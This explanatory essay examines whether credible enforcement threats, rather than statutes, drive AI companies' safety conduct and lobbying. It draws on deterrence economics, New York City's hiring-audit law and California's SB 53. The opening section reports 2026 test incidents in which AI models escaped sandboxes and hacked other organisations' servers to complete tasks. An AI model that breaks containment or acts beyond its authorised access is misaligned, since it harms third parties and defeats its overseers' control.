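# Why the threat of enforcement, not the existence of laws, may drive AI companies' attitudes to regulation

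## The claim, its terms and the events of 2026 behind it

Companies may respond less to what the law requires than to the chance of being punished for breaking it. If this is true of AI companies, a statute would change little by itself, and a company's behaviour, safety spending and support for new laws would all depend on how likely it thinks enforcement is. This claim entered public debate in the second half of 2026, after four AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

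### The testing incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models had then broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for their test task, as Tucker reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent to OpenAI on August 3.

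The disclosure prompted Anthropic, another developer of leading models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later explained that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. On September 9 the company added a fourth case, which its first search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Meta and Google made similar disclosures about their own models. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and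 security efforts* (2026) noted that the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and that it then took unauthorised actions.

Investigations followed, and within weeks the heads of several AI companies were asking for regulation. Critics replied that the companies really wanted relief from existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the labs were asking for a "liability exemption", and that the best guarantee of safety was to hold them liable for what they build, as Bracken reported in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argued that the industry wanted to escape law as it normally operates, and cited its wish for immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone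 and the pre-emption of state law (its displacement by federal law). The blunter claim that AI companies fear existing law is an inference from arguments like these.

Bessent's phrase covers two different exemptions. Companies sought the first, from antitrust law, in September. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described it as a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, while the published plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. A company with either waiver would still owe damages to a firm that its models had hacked. The second exemption, which critics raised, is from liability for harm. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit such liability, as Bracken also noted.

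### Law on the books and enforcement

The distinction in this dispute, between law as written and law as practised, is more than a century old. In 1910 the American jurist Roscoe Pound published "Law in Books and Law in Action", which opens with a scene from *Huckleberry Finn*. Tom Sawyer wants to free a prisoner by digging under a cabin, and insists on using a knife because prisoners in books dig with knives. After hours of digging, he has blisters and has made little progress. He asks Huck for a knife, throws away the one Huck offers, and asks again until Huck understands and hands him a pickaxe. Tom digs with the pickaxe but keeps calling it a knife. Pound thought lawyers had always done much the same, keeping the official rule while quietly using something else.

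Pound blamed legal thinking that had shut itself off from the social sciences, overly rigid legislation, and a slow and expensive justice system. By "action" Pound meant chiefly what courts do with statutes, as Decoux explains in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, a French translation of the article with an introduction. Writers now invoke the article more for its title than for its content, and the argument about AI companies uses it the same way. A judge can bend a rule only once there is a case, but the worry about AI companies is that a duty will exist and no official or injured person will bring one.

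Law on the books means a duty set down in a statute or rule, whether or not anyone acts on breaches of it. Enforcement means what officials or private plaintiffs do about breaches: inquiries, orders, fines, lawsuits and prosecutions. A threat of enforcement is credible when a company believes that breaking the law will lead to enforcement. That belief matters more than the enforcement record, so a new statute can pose a credible threat before any cases are brought if its enforcer looks eager, while a change in an agency's leadership can remove the threat from an old statute that has produced many cases.

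If American law does not cover AI agents acting on their own, a lack of prosecutions is weak evidence of how willing officials are to enforce it, because there may be no clear breach to prosecute. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the OpenAI incident would read like an indictment with a confession inside it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson noted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Nobody at the companies appears to have told the models to break in anywhere. The White House has said that it prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but experts doubt that American law covers such agents, as Stanciuc reported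 in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

### Who enforces, and what they can impose

In the United States, four groups can act against an AI company, and they differ both in what they must prove and in what they can impose.

| Enforcer | What it can impose or obtain | What it must usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Federal regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders to stop or change a practice; fines, mostly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule | A breach of the agency's own statute, such as an unfair or deceptive practice |
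| Federal prosecutors | Criminal fines and restitution; prison for individuals | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt, often including knowledge or intent |
| State attorneys general | Civil penalties, court orders, repayment to consumers | A breach of state law, often on consumer protection or privacy |
| Private plaintiffs | Damages, court orders, settlements | An injury of their own and a legal claim that covers it |

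Prosecutors can seek the heaviest penalties but have the hardest case to prove. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that the current hacking statute would not be the place to look for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thought the companies' position weakens with each incident, because a company that has seen several cannot say, as the first one could, that it had no idea its models would do this. Another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, but would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Lawyers call this freedom to choose which violations to pursue prosecutorial discretion.

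Regulators do not have to prove a crime. Some of Johnson's interviewees suggested that the FTC could treat unauthorised hacking by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Teachout stressed that the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop a company from selling shares to the public if the company has hidden serious risks from investors.

State attorneys general can put pressure on a company before they file anything. In the letter of August 3, the signatories told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, warned that courts could penalise it for failing to do so, and asked it to halt the kind of test that had gone wrong. A request in a letter does not bind a company as a court order would, but the company's lawyers can learn from it which officials are watching and which documents would be central to a lawsuit.

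Private plaintiffs can sue without an official's permission, either under the general law of negligence or defective products or under a statute that gives injured people the power to sue, known as a private right of action. Defamation and wrongful-death suits against AI companies were already under way, and one had ended in a settlement, according to Tech Policy Press. Private suits do not always push companies towards caution. In September 2026 plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit challenged a step that the companies presented as a safety measure.

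The spread of power across these groups matters to the critics' case because, Teachout argued, state officials and private plaintiffs can still act when an industry has captured the federal regulator. Pre-emption may leave fewer people able to bring a case, so it can lighten a company's burden even if the federal law that replaces the state laws is stricter on paper.

### Three outcomes that can move separately

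"Taking regulation seriously" can mean at least three things. Compliance means doing what the law requires. Safety investment means the money, staff or time a company puts into preventing harm, or the revenue it gives up to do so. Attitude to regulation means the positions a company takes in public and in lobbying.

A company can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. It can file every report that a statute demands and spend nothing extra on prevention. It can also spend on prevention when no statute requires it, as Anthropic did when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, a delay VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). On September 29 the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, which was a public position but created no new legal duty. Evidence about one outcome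 is therefore weak evidence about another. For instance, a study showing that fines improve record-keeping would not show whether anyone is safer.

### The argument as premises

The claim about AI companies rests on three premises:

1. A law that nobody is expected to enforce changes conduct little.
2. A credible threat of enforcement changes conduct and raises safety investment.
3. A company's stance on new laws reflects the threats it faces under existing ones.

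The premise about unenforced laws would be false if companies regularly obeyed rules they believed would not be enforced. They might do so because their lawyers treat any written duty as binding, because customers and insurers insist on it, or because managers think they ought to obey the law. Compliance before the first fine does not refute the premise, since the company may have expected a fine. Testing the premise therefore requires some evidence of what companies expected.

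Anthropic's delay shows that safety investment can rise without a penalty, but it is not a clear counterexample because it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with no legal exposure at all. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight in September. But attorneys general had already written to OpenAI, and plaintiffs were in court, so a legal threat existed even if nobody had carried it out.

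Teachout's version of the deterrence premise is that a company must disclose grave risks to investors, who will not fund a product that carries high liability, so the company does not build it. This seems too quick, because the leaders of the largest AI companies have warned for years that their technology could be catastrophic, and investors have kept funding them. A stronger threat might work better. Kahn, in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026), described growing support for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. Kahn also warned that this might fail and could curtail the development of open-source AI. It would count against the premise if the threat rose and companies did not change their conduct, or if they spent more on lawyers and records but no more on prevention.

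The premise about companies' attitudes is the hardest to test, partly because it can be read so that a threatened company confirms it whether the company opposes new laws or supports them. The critics make a more definite claim, that companies under threat favour new laws that would narrow or replace their existing legal exposure. It would count against this claim if companies with very different exposure took the same position, or if a company kept the same position while its exposure changed.

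Other explanations could account for the same behaviour. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, saw Amodei's plan as an attempt at regulatory capture, through rules whose fixed costs large labs can absorb and small ones cannot. The companies might also be alarmed by their own models. The timing does not show which explanation is right, because the testing incidents gave the companies more reason to fear both the law and their models in the same few weeks. Meta disclosed an incident but is not among the companies that VandeHei and Allen list as calling for limits. Microsoft is on that list, though it was not one of the four companies whose disclosures began the dispute. This is weak evidence against the idea that legal exposure alone decides a company's stance, because it comes from only a handful of companies.

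## How a company weighs a penalty it may never pay

Economists have a standard version of the idea that companies respond more to the threat behind a law than to its wording. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder, so it extends easily to companies.

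For a company, the theory comes down to one comparison. The company breaks a rule when

G > p(F + L)

Here G is what the company gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that officials catch and sanction it, F is the fine, and L is whatever else it then loses, such as customers or contracts. The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970) gave the simplest case, in which a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a certain loss of $100. Becker used a single term for punishment, converted into money. Splitting that term into F and L separates the fine, which a legislature sets, from the other losses, which it doesn't.

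### A worked example

Suppose a company can gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard, perhaps because its product then reaches the market a few weeks sooner. If the law caps the fine at $1 million and the company would lose nothing else, it would come out $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be punished, so more policing would not remove the incentive to skip the safeguard.

Now suppose the maximum fine is 3% of turnover and the company turns over $20 billion a year. The fine is $600 million, and the threat deters once p exceeds 50/600, or 8.3%. (AI laws use both fixed ceilings and ceilings based on turnover.) But companies rarely pay large fines quickly. If the company expects to pay after five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, $600 million is worth about $373 million today, and p must exceed 13.4% for the threat to deter. Drawing out the case therefore cuts the penalty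 by more than a third in today's terms, even if the company loses.

Other losses also change the result. The last two rows below add $200 million of lost business to the two original cases and leave out the delay.

| Illustrative case, with a gain of $50 million | Loss if sanctioned | Chance of sanction needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $600 million fine | $600 million | Above 8.3% |
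| $600 million fine, paid after five years | $373 million in today's terms | Above 13.4% |
| $1 million cap, plus $200 million in other losses | $201 million | Above about 25% |
| $600 million fine, plus $200 million in other losses | $800 million | Above about 6.3% |

The prospect of losing business is nearly all that deters a company whose fine is capped at $1 million, though it barely matters to a company that already fears the large fine. So nobody can tell from the statute alone whether a low cap will fail to deter companies.

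The chance of sanction is the product of three chances: that someone detects the breach, that an agency pursues it, and that the agency wins or obtains a settlement. If these are 60%, 40% and 50%, p is 12%, which is high enough for the $600 million fine to deter. If new leadership at the agency halves the share of cases it pursues, p falls to 6% and the same fine no longer deters, even though the law has not changed.

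Companies can also lower their chance of being penalized. Stigler observed that regulated businesses may lobby to limit an agency's budget, or to load the agency with costly tasks that force it to drop other work. He also complained that agencies pursue many easy cases to make their records look better, instead of pursuing frequent violators and those who do the most damage. If that habit persists, a company whose breach is serious but hard to prove has less to fear than it would seem from the agency's case count.

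Repeated offences, however, raise a company's chance of being convicted. Stigler calculated that if each offence carries a chance p of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction over n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A company that skips a safeguard on ten releases, at a 5% risk each time, has a 40% chance of being convicted at least once. It also gains from the violation ten times, so repetition alone does not make skipping the safeguard unprofitable. But Stigler thought that p rises after each conviction, because the agency learns the offender's habits.

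A flat penalty also doesn't discourage an offender from doing something worse. Stigler wrote that if a thief will lose a hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. Marginal deterrence is economists' term for the principle that a worse offence should carry a worse expected penalty. Without it, a company that would get the maximum fine for skipping one test faces no further fine for skipping the rest.

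### Why certainty tends to deter more than severity

In the formula, a larger fine can offset a lower chance of being fined. A 10% chance of paying $600 million and a 20% chance of paying $300 million both give an expected penalty of $60 million. This seems to imply that governments should enforce the law cheaply, with few inspectors and enormous fines, since inspectors cost money and a fine only moves money from one party to another.

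Becker showed that a small, likely fine and a large, unlikely one with the same expected value deter a company equally only if it is indifferent to risk. The large, unlikely fine deters it more if it dislikes risk and less if it likes risk. People with experience of the courts had long held that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity, which in Becker's model can be true only if offenders like risk.

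Later research gives the old belief a good deal of support. In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence for economists, the criminologist Nagin (2013) found that a greater police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. In a later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the claim, arguing that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than anything that happens afterward.

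Some of the studies in that chapter show that harsher penalties can be a weak deterrent. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions were arrested about 20% less often than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one, a moderate response to a very large threat. Randi Hjalmarsson found that when young men reached the age at which adult courts would try them, their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

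David Weisburd and colleagues ran a field trial of ways to get people to pay overdue court fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concluded that certainty deters only if it leads to something the offender would dislike. The penalty in the example, capped at $1 million, does not meet that condition.

Most of the evidence on deterrence concerns individuals and prison, and the finding that severity matters little seems the least likely to carry over to companies. A twentieth year in prison may add little to the dread of the first nineteen, but a company's second $100 million of fines costs it as much as its first, at least until money runs short. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US Justice Department's research agency, attributes the weak effect of severe penalties partly to offenders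 not knowing what the penalties are. A large company has lawyers to tell it the maximum fine. Delay also affects fines and prison terms differently. As Nagin noted, a person may want to get a prison term over with, while anyone who owes a fine gains by paying later.

Nagin's explanation for the power of certainty probably applies to companies too. An arrest can damage people's standing with friends, family and employers, whatever sentence follows. A company can lose customers when a breach becomes public, well before an agency proves anything. The formula then needs two probabilities, the chance of publicity for L and the chance of a sanction for F. Suppose the $1 million cap applies, the chance of a sanction is only 5%, the chance of publicity is 30%, and $200 million of business is at stake. Publicity alone then has an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the $50 million gain.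 In the testing incidents of 2026, the AI companies themselves made the facts public before any official had decided whether to bring a case. If customers care about such incidents, the prospect of publicity could have deterred carelessness without a fine. If they don't, L is close to zero and deterrence depends on the fine.

### Harm larger than the company can pay for

Rare but enormous penalties also fail when the company cannot pay them. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay a court's award in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability exactly like one that leads to $30,000, because either takes everything. In the same way, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on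 running it safely.

In Shavell's model, a company chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost. More care lowers the chance of an accident, r(x). If an accident would do harm H, the best level of care for society minimises x + r(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If the company is indifferent to risk and its assets, A, are smaller than H, it minimises x + r(x)A instead. The smaller A is, the less care the company takes, and with few enough assets it takes none.

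Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, twenty times its cost. But a company with $30 billion of assets can lose only $30 billion, so under strict liability the safeguard would save it an expected $30 million. Even if the company were certain to be held liable for the catastrophe, the threat would be too small to give it a financial reason to buy the safeguard.

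Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less than due care. If due care includes the safeguard, the company can escape liability by installing it, which removes a 0.2% chance of losing $30 billion. That is worth $60 million, so the company buys the safeguard. This result counts against strict liability, which has growing support as a way of making AI companies careful. But Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that strict liability can induce more care than negligence if care costs money. In Shavell's model, a careful company also pays nothing under negligence for the harm it still causes, so it may take up a dangerous activity that it would have avoided if it had to pay.

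Insurance could in principle cover harm that exceeds a company's assets. But Shavell's person with $30,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. A government can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, found that either rule can improve decisions but may also shut out parties with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Insurers may also not want the business. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model by a compliance consultant, treats the exclusions that insurers introduced for generative AI in January 2026 as a shock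 that leaves an AI provider with only its own capital to back its promises.

A company may escape paying for harm because it lacks the assets or because it is unlikely to be detected. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, argued for treating these as separate problems, after earlier literature had used the terms for them interchangeably. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stigler proposed correcting for a low chance of detection, p, by multiplying the penalty by 1/p, so that an offender with a one-in-ten chance of detection pays ten times the harm and enforcement costs. Raising the penalty does not help when a company already lacks the assets to pay for the harm.

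Penalising a company for lacking the safeguard, before any catastrophe, avoids the ceiling. The company with $30 billion of assets can easily pay a $600 million fine, and it will buy the same $50 million safeguard if the chance of being fined is above 8.3%. However, someone must be able to tell that the safeguard is missing before anything goes wrong, which is harder than noticing a disaster.

### When a fine becomes a price

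The formula assumes that introducing a fine changes nothing else. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, reported a field experiment in which that assumption appears to have failed. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. The contract set no penalty for lateness.

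The researchers only counted late arrivals for the first four weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. Monthly fees were 1,400 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

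Lateness rose at the six centres with a fine. Based on the figures for each centre, they averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine, about 16 while it applied and nearly 19 after it ended. The four centres without a fine went from 10 to about 9 and then 8. The original data show no significant change after the fine ended. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports an 18-week follow-up at ten centres, where lateness again rose under the fine and then rose significantly further after it ended. The increase was greatest among families who had already often been late.

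Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that, before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have expelled their child. They inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and still believed this after the fine was removed. The second is that a norm had kept parents from abusing the teacher's patience, which they saw as a favour, but once it had a price they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked.

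Gneezy and Rustichini accepted, however, that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. When other researchers put the same situation to people in an online survey, the respondents answered as deterrence theory predicts. The fine made them less willing to be late, and its effect ended when the fine was removed. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but parents at twelve fined centres in one country are too narrow a sample to support a strong general rule.

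For companies, the information explanation seems more relevant. Detection at the day-care centres was certain, but the penalty was still too small to work. A company that had feared an open-ended lawsuit might likewise learn from a low statutory cap the most it stands to lose. This would happen only if the cap replaced other liability, or if the company believed that it did. Under the norm explanation, the fine reduces L, the company's other losses. Suppose customers come to see a breach as settled once the company has paid its $1 million, and the other losses fall from $200 million to $40 million. The total penalty is then $41 million, less than the $50 million gain, and the new fine has removed a deterrent that existed without it.

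### Who inside the company does the weighing

In practice, the people who decide whether to keep a safeguard each bear a different part of the risk, whereas the discussion so far has treated the company as a single decision-maker with one set of gains and losses.

In the earlier example of a $600 million fine with a 20% chance of sanction, the company's expected penalty is $120 million against a gain of $50 million, so it ought to keep the safeguard. But the executive in charge might receive a $2 million bonus for launching on time, and forfeit $5 million if the company paid a fine while the executive still worked there. If the case will take years and there is a 50% chance that the executive will have left by then, the executive's expected loss is 20% of half of $5 million, or $500,000. The executive can therefore expect to gain from skipping the safeguard even though the company can expect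 to lose, and would still expect to gain at any chance of sanction below 80%.

A company lawyer may lean the other way. The lawyer gets no bonus for the launch but may take the blame for a breach of a written rule, and so may object even when the chance of a sanction is far below 8.3%. This is one way a company could comply even though its expected penalty is low. Engineers may be the first to know that a safeguard does not work, but may know little about the law that requires it. They can also raise p by reporting a breach to an agency, which makes detection much more likely.

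A company can use pay and contracts to pass its own risks on to the people who make its decisions, for example by holding back an executive's bonus for five years. In economic theory, this means the split between the company and its decision-makers should not matter. But no executive can repay a $600 million fine, so the judgment-proof problem applies to individuals too. The board also needs to know which decisions to penalise, and it may rely on the same executive to report them.

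The formula therefore predicts how a fine will affect shareholders better than it predicts what a company will do. A larger fine may change little if it does not affect the person choosing between adding the safeguard and keeping the launch date. Prison affects that person directly, since a company cannot serve an executive's sentence, but it requires the kind of case that prosecutors find hardest to prove.

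## What makes a threat of enforcement credible: three AI laws compared

A company can estimate its chance of a penalty only by judging four things about the officials who would impose it. The first is their legal power, meaning what the statute lets them demand and impose. The second is their capacity, meaning the staff and expertise to use that power. The third is their willingness to act, which a company judges mainly from what they have done before. The fourth is their ability to prove a breach, which depends on how precisely the law defines the duty and on who holds the evidence.

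In the formula for the expected penalty, legal power sets the fine, F, and the other three parts largely set p, the chance that the company pays it. Capacity mostly affects the chance that officials notice a breach, willingness the chance that they pursue it, and proof the chance that they win. These chances multiply, so one very weak part can make p small even if the others are strong. An agency that detects 90% of breaches and pursues 90% of those, but can prove only 5% of its cases, penalises about 4% of breaches.

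Three AI laws vary widely in strength on these four parts. New York City has a law on hiring algorithms, California has one on the most capable AI models, and the European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Each law relies mainly on one public body for enforcement, so if that body does nothing, few others can enforce it.

### The enforcement pyramid

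Regulators rarely start with a fine, and in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that they usually shouldn't. Their enforcement pyramid ranks a regulator's options by severity, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists, and comes back down if it cooperates. The pyramid narrows because most cases should end in persuasion and very few should reach the top.

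On this account, persuasion works because the company knows what will follow if it refuses. Persuasion is also cheap and doesn't antagonise managers who would have obeyed anyway. Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one, because companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is to close them down will hardly ever use it.

If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, the number of fines an agency has issued is a poor measure of how credible its threat is. An agency may have issued none because its threat is so credible that companies settle everything in conversation, or because it has no credible threat. To tell which, it helps to look at whether companies give up anything important to them in those conversations, and whether the agency escalates when one refuses. Even when it relies on persuasion, the agency needs evidence to tell a cooperative company from one that only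 sends polite replies.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Each year they must have an independent auditor test whether the software favours people of one sex, race or ethnicity over another. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

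That autumn, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits posted by only 18 employers and notices to candidates posted by 13 (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

Many of the roughly 95% of employers that posted no audit may have had no duty to post one. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered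 a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

One employer in the survey said it used such software elsewhere but avoided it for New York jobs to comply with the law. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had yet filed a complaint. This is a small piece of evidence against the premise that a law changes little unless companies expect enforcement, though the employer may have expected enforcement later.

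Besides weak enforcement, fear of discrimination lawsuits may help explain the missing audits. American agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Local Law 144 sets no such standard, but an employer that publishes a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. If failure to post counts as a single continuing violation, the maximum penalty is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the published audits, only nine of 386 ratios fell below four-fifths.

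Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they were. Such employers would be disobeying Local Law 144 because they feared enforcement of discrimination law, which is the more credible threat.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli later audited the city's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the auditors called it "ineffective". The department had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff routed only three correctly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17, according to a software vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

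The difference between one and 17 suggests that the law's vagueness does not fully explain the city's poor record, because the auditors worked with the same law. Much of the trouble was a lack of capacity. But according to DiNapoli's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Better-trained staff would not fully solve that problem. Wright and colleagues noted that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative or to demand an employer's records.

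Officials may not learn much from a published audit either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to examine an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An official who suspected a poor audit would therefore have little to judge it against.

The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If the city adopts them, employers could face a more credible threat of enforcement without any change to the law.

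### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to follow it. The law bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance and from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

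Only the state attorney general can bring a case under SB 53. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explained. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The worked example above used the same $1 million ceiling, for a company that gained $50 million by skipping a safeguard. A court would have to impose the maximum penalty for 50 separate violations to cancel out that gain. Unless violations accumulate quickly, most of the deterrence has to come from lost business. But the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with the state, but it also removes some of the publicity that would have made a low penalty a stronger deterrent.

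The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model whose cybersecurity risk OpenAI had rated "high". The Midas Project said the plan required models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

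OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It read the plan as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

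The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the plan did not look ambiguous to him. Even if it was, OpenAI had written it and could have clarified it before the release.

To win a case on these facts, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to adopt one reading of a document the defendant wrote, and possibly to reject the defendant's measurement of its own model. SB 53 makes companies' promises binding, so a breach of a precise promise should be easy to prove, but this also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law as setting a very low floor, since a company may choose its own plan and change it whenever it needs to. A proven breach would be embarrassing,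 because a company shouldn't find it hard to obey a rule it can rewrite at will. But the company may also have rewritten its plan before anyone can allege a breach.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Such caution is normal, and California has also subpoenaed OpenAI, so silence about one complaint doesn't mean that officials are doing nothing. But it leaves other developers with little information about whether the law will be enforced. The attorney general's first annual report under the law isn't due until 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

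The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 exposed a larger gap, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. An unauthorised release of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explained. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

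Legislators chose this threshold. According to the Assembly's analysis, one change to the bill narrowed some types of incident to those that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED soon after the hack that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his stricter original bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked for a stronger SB 53.

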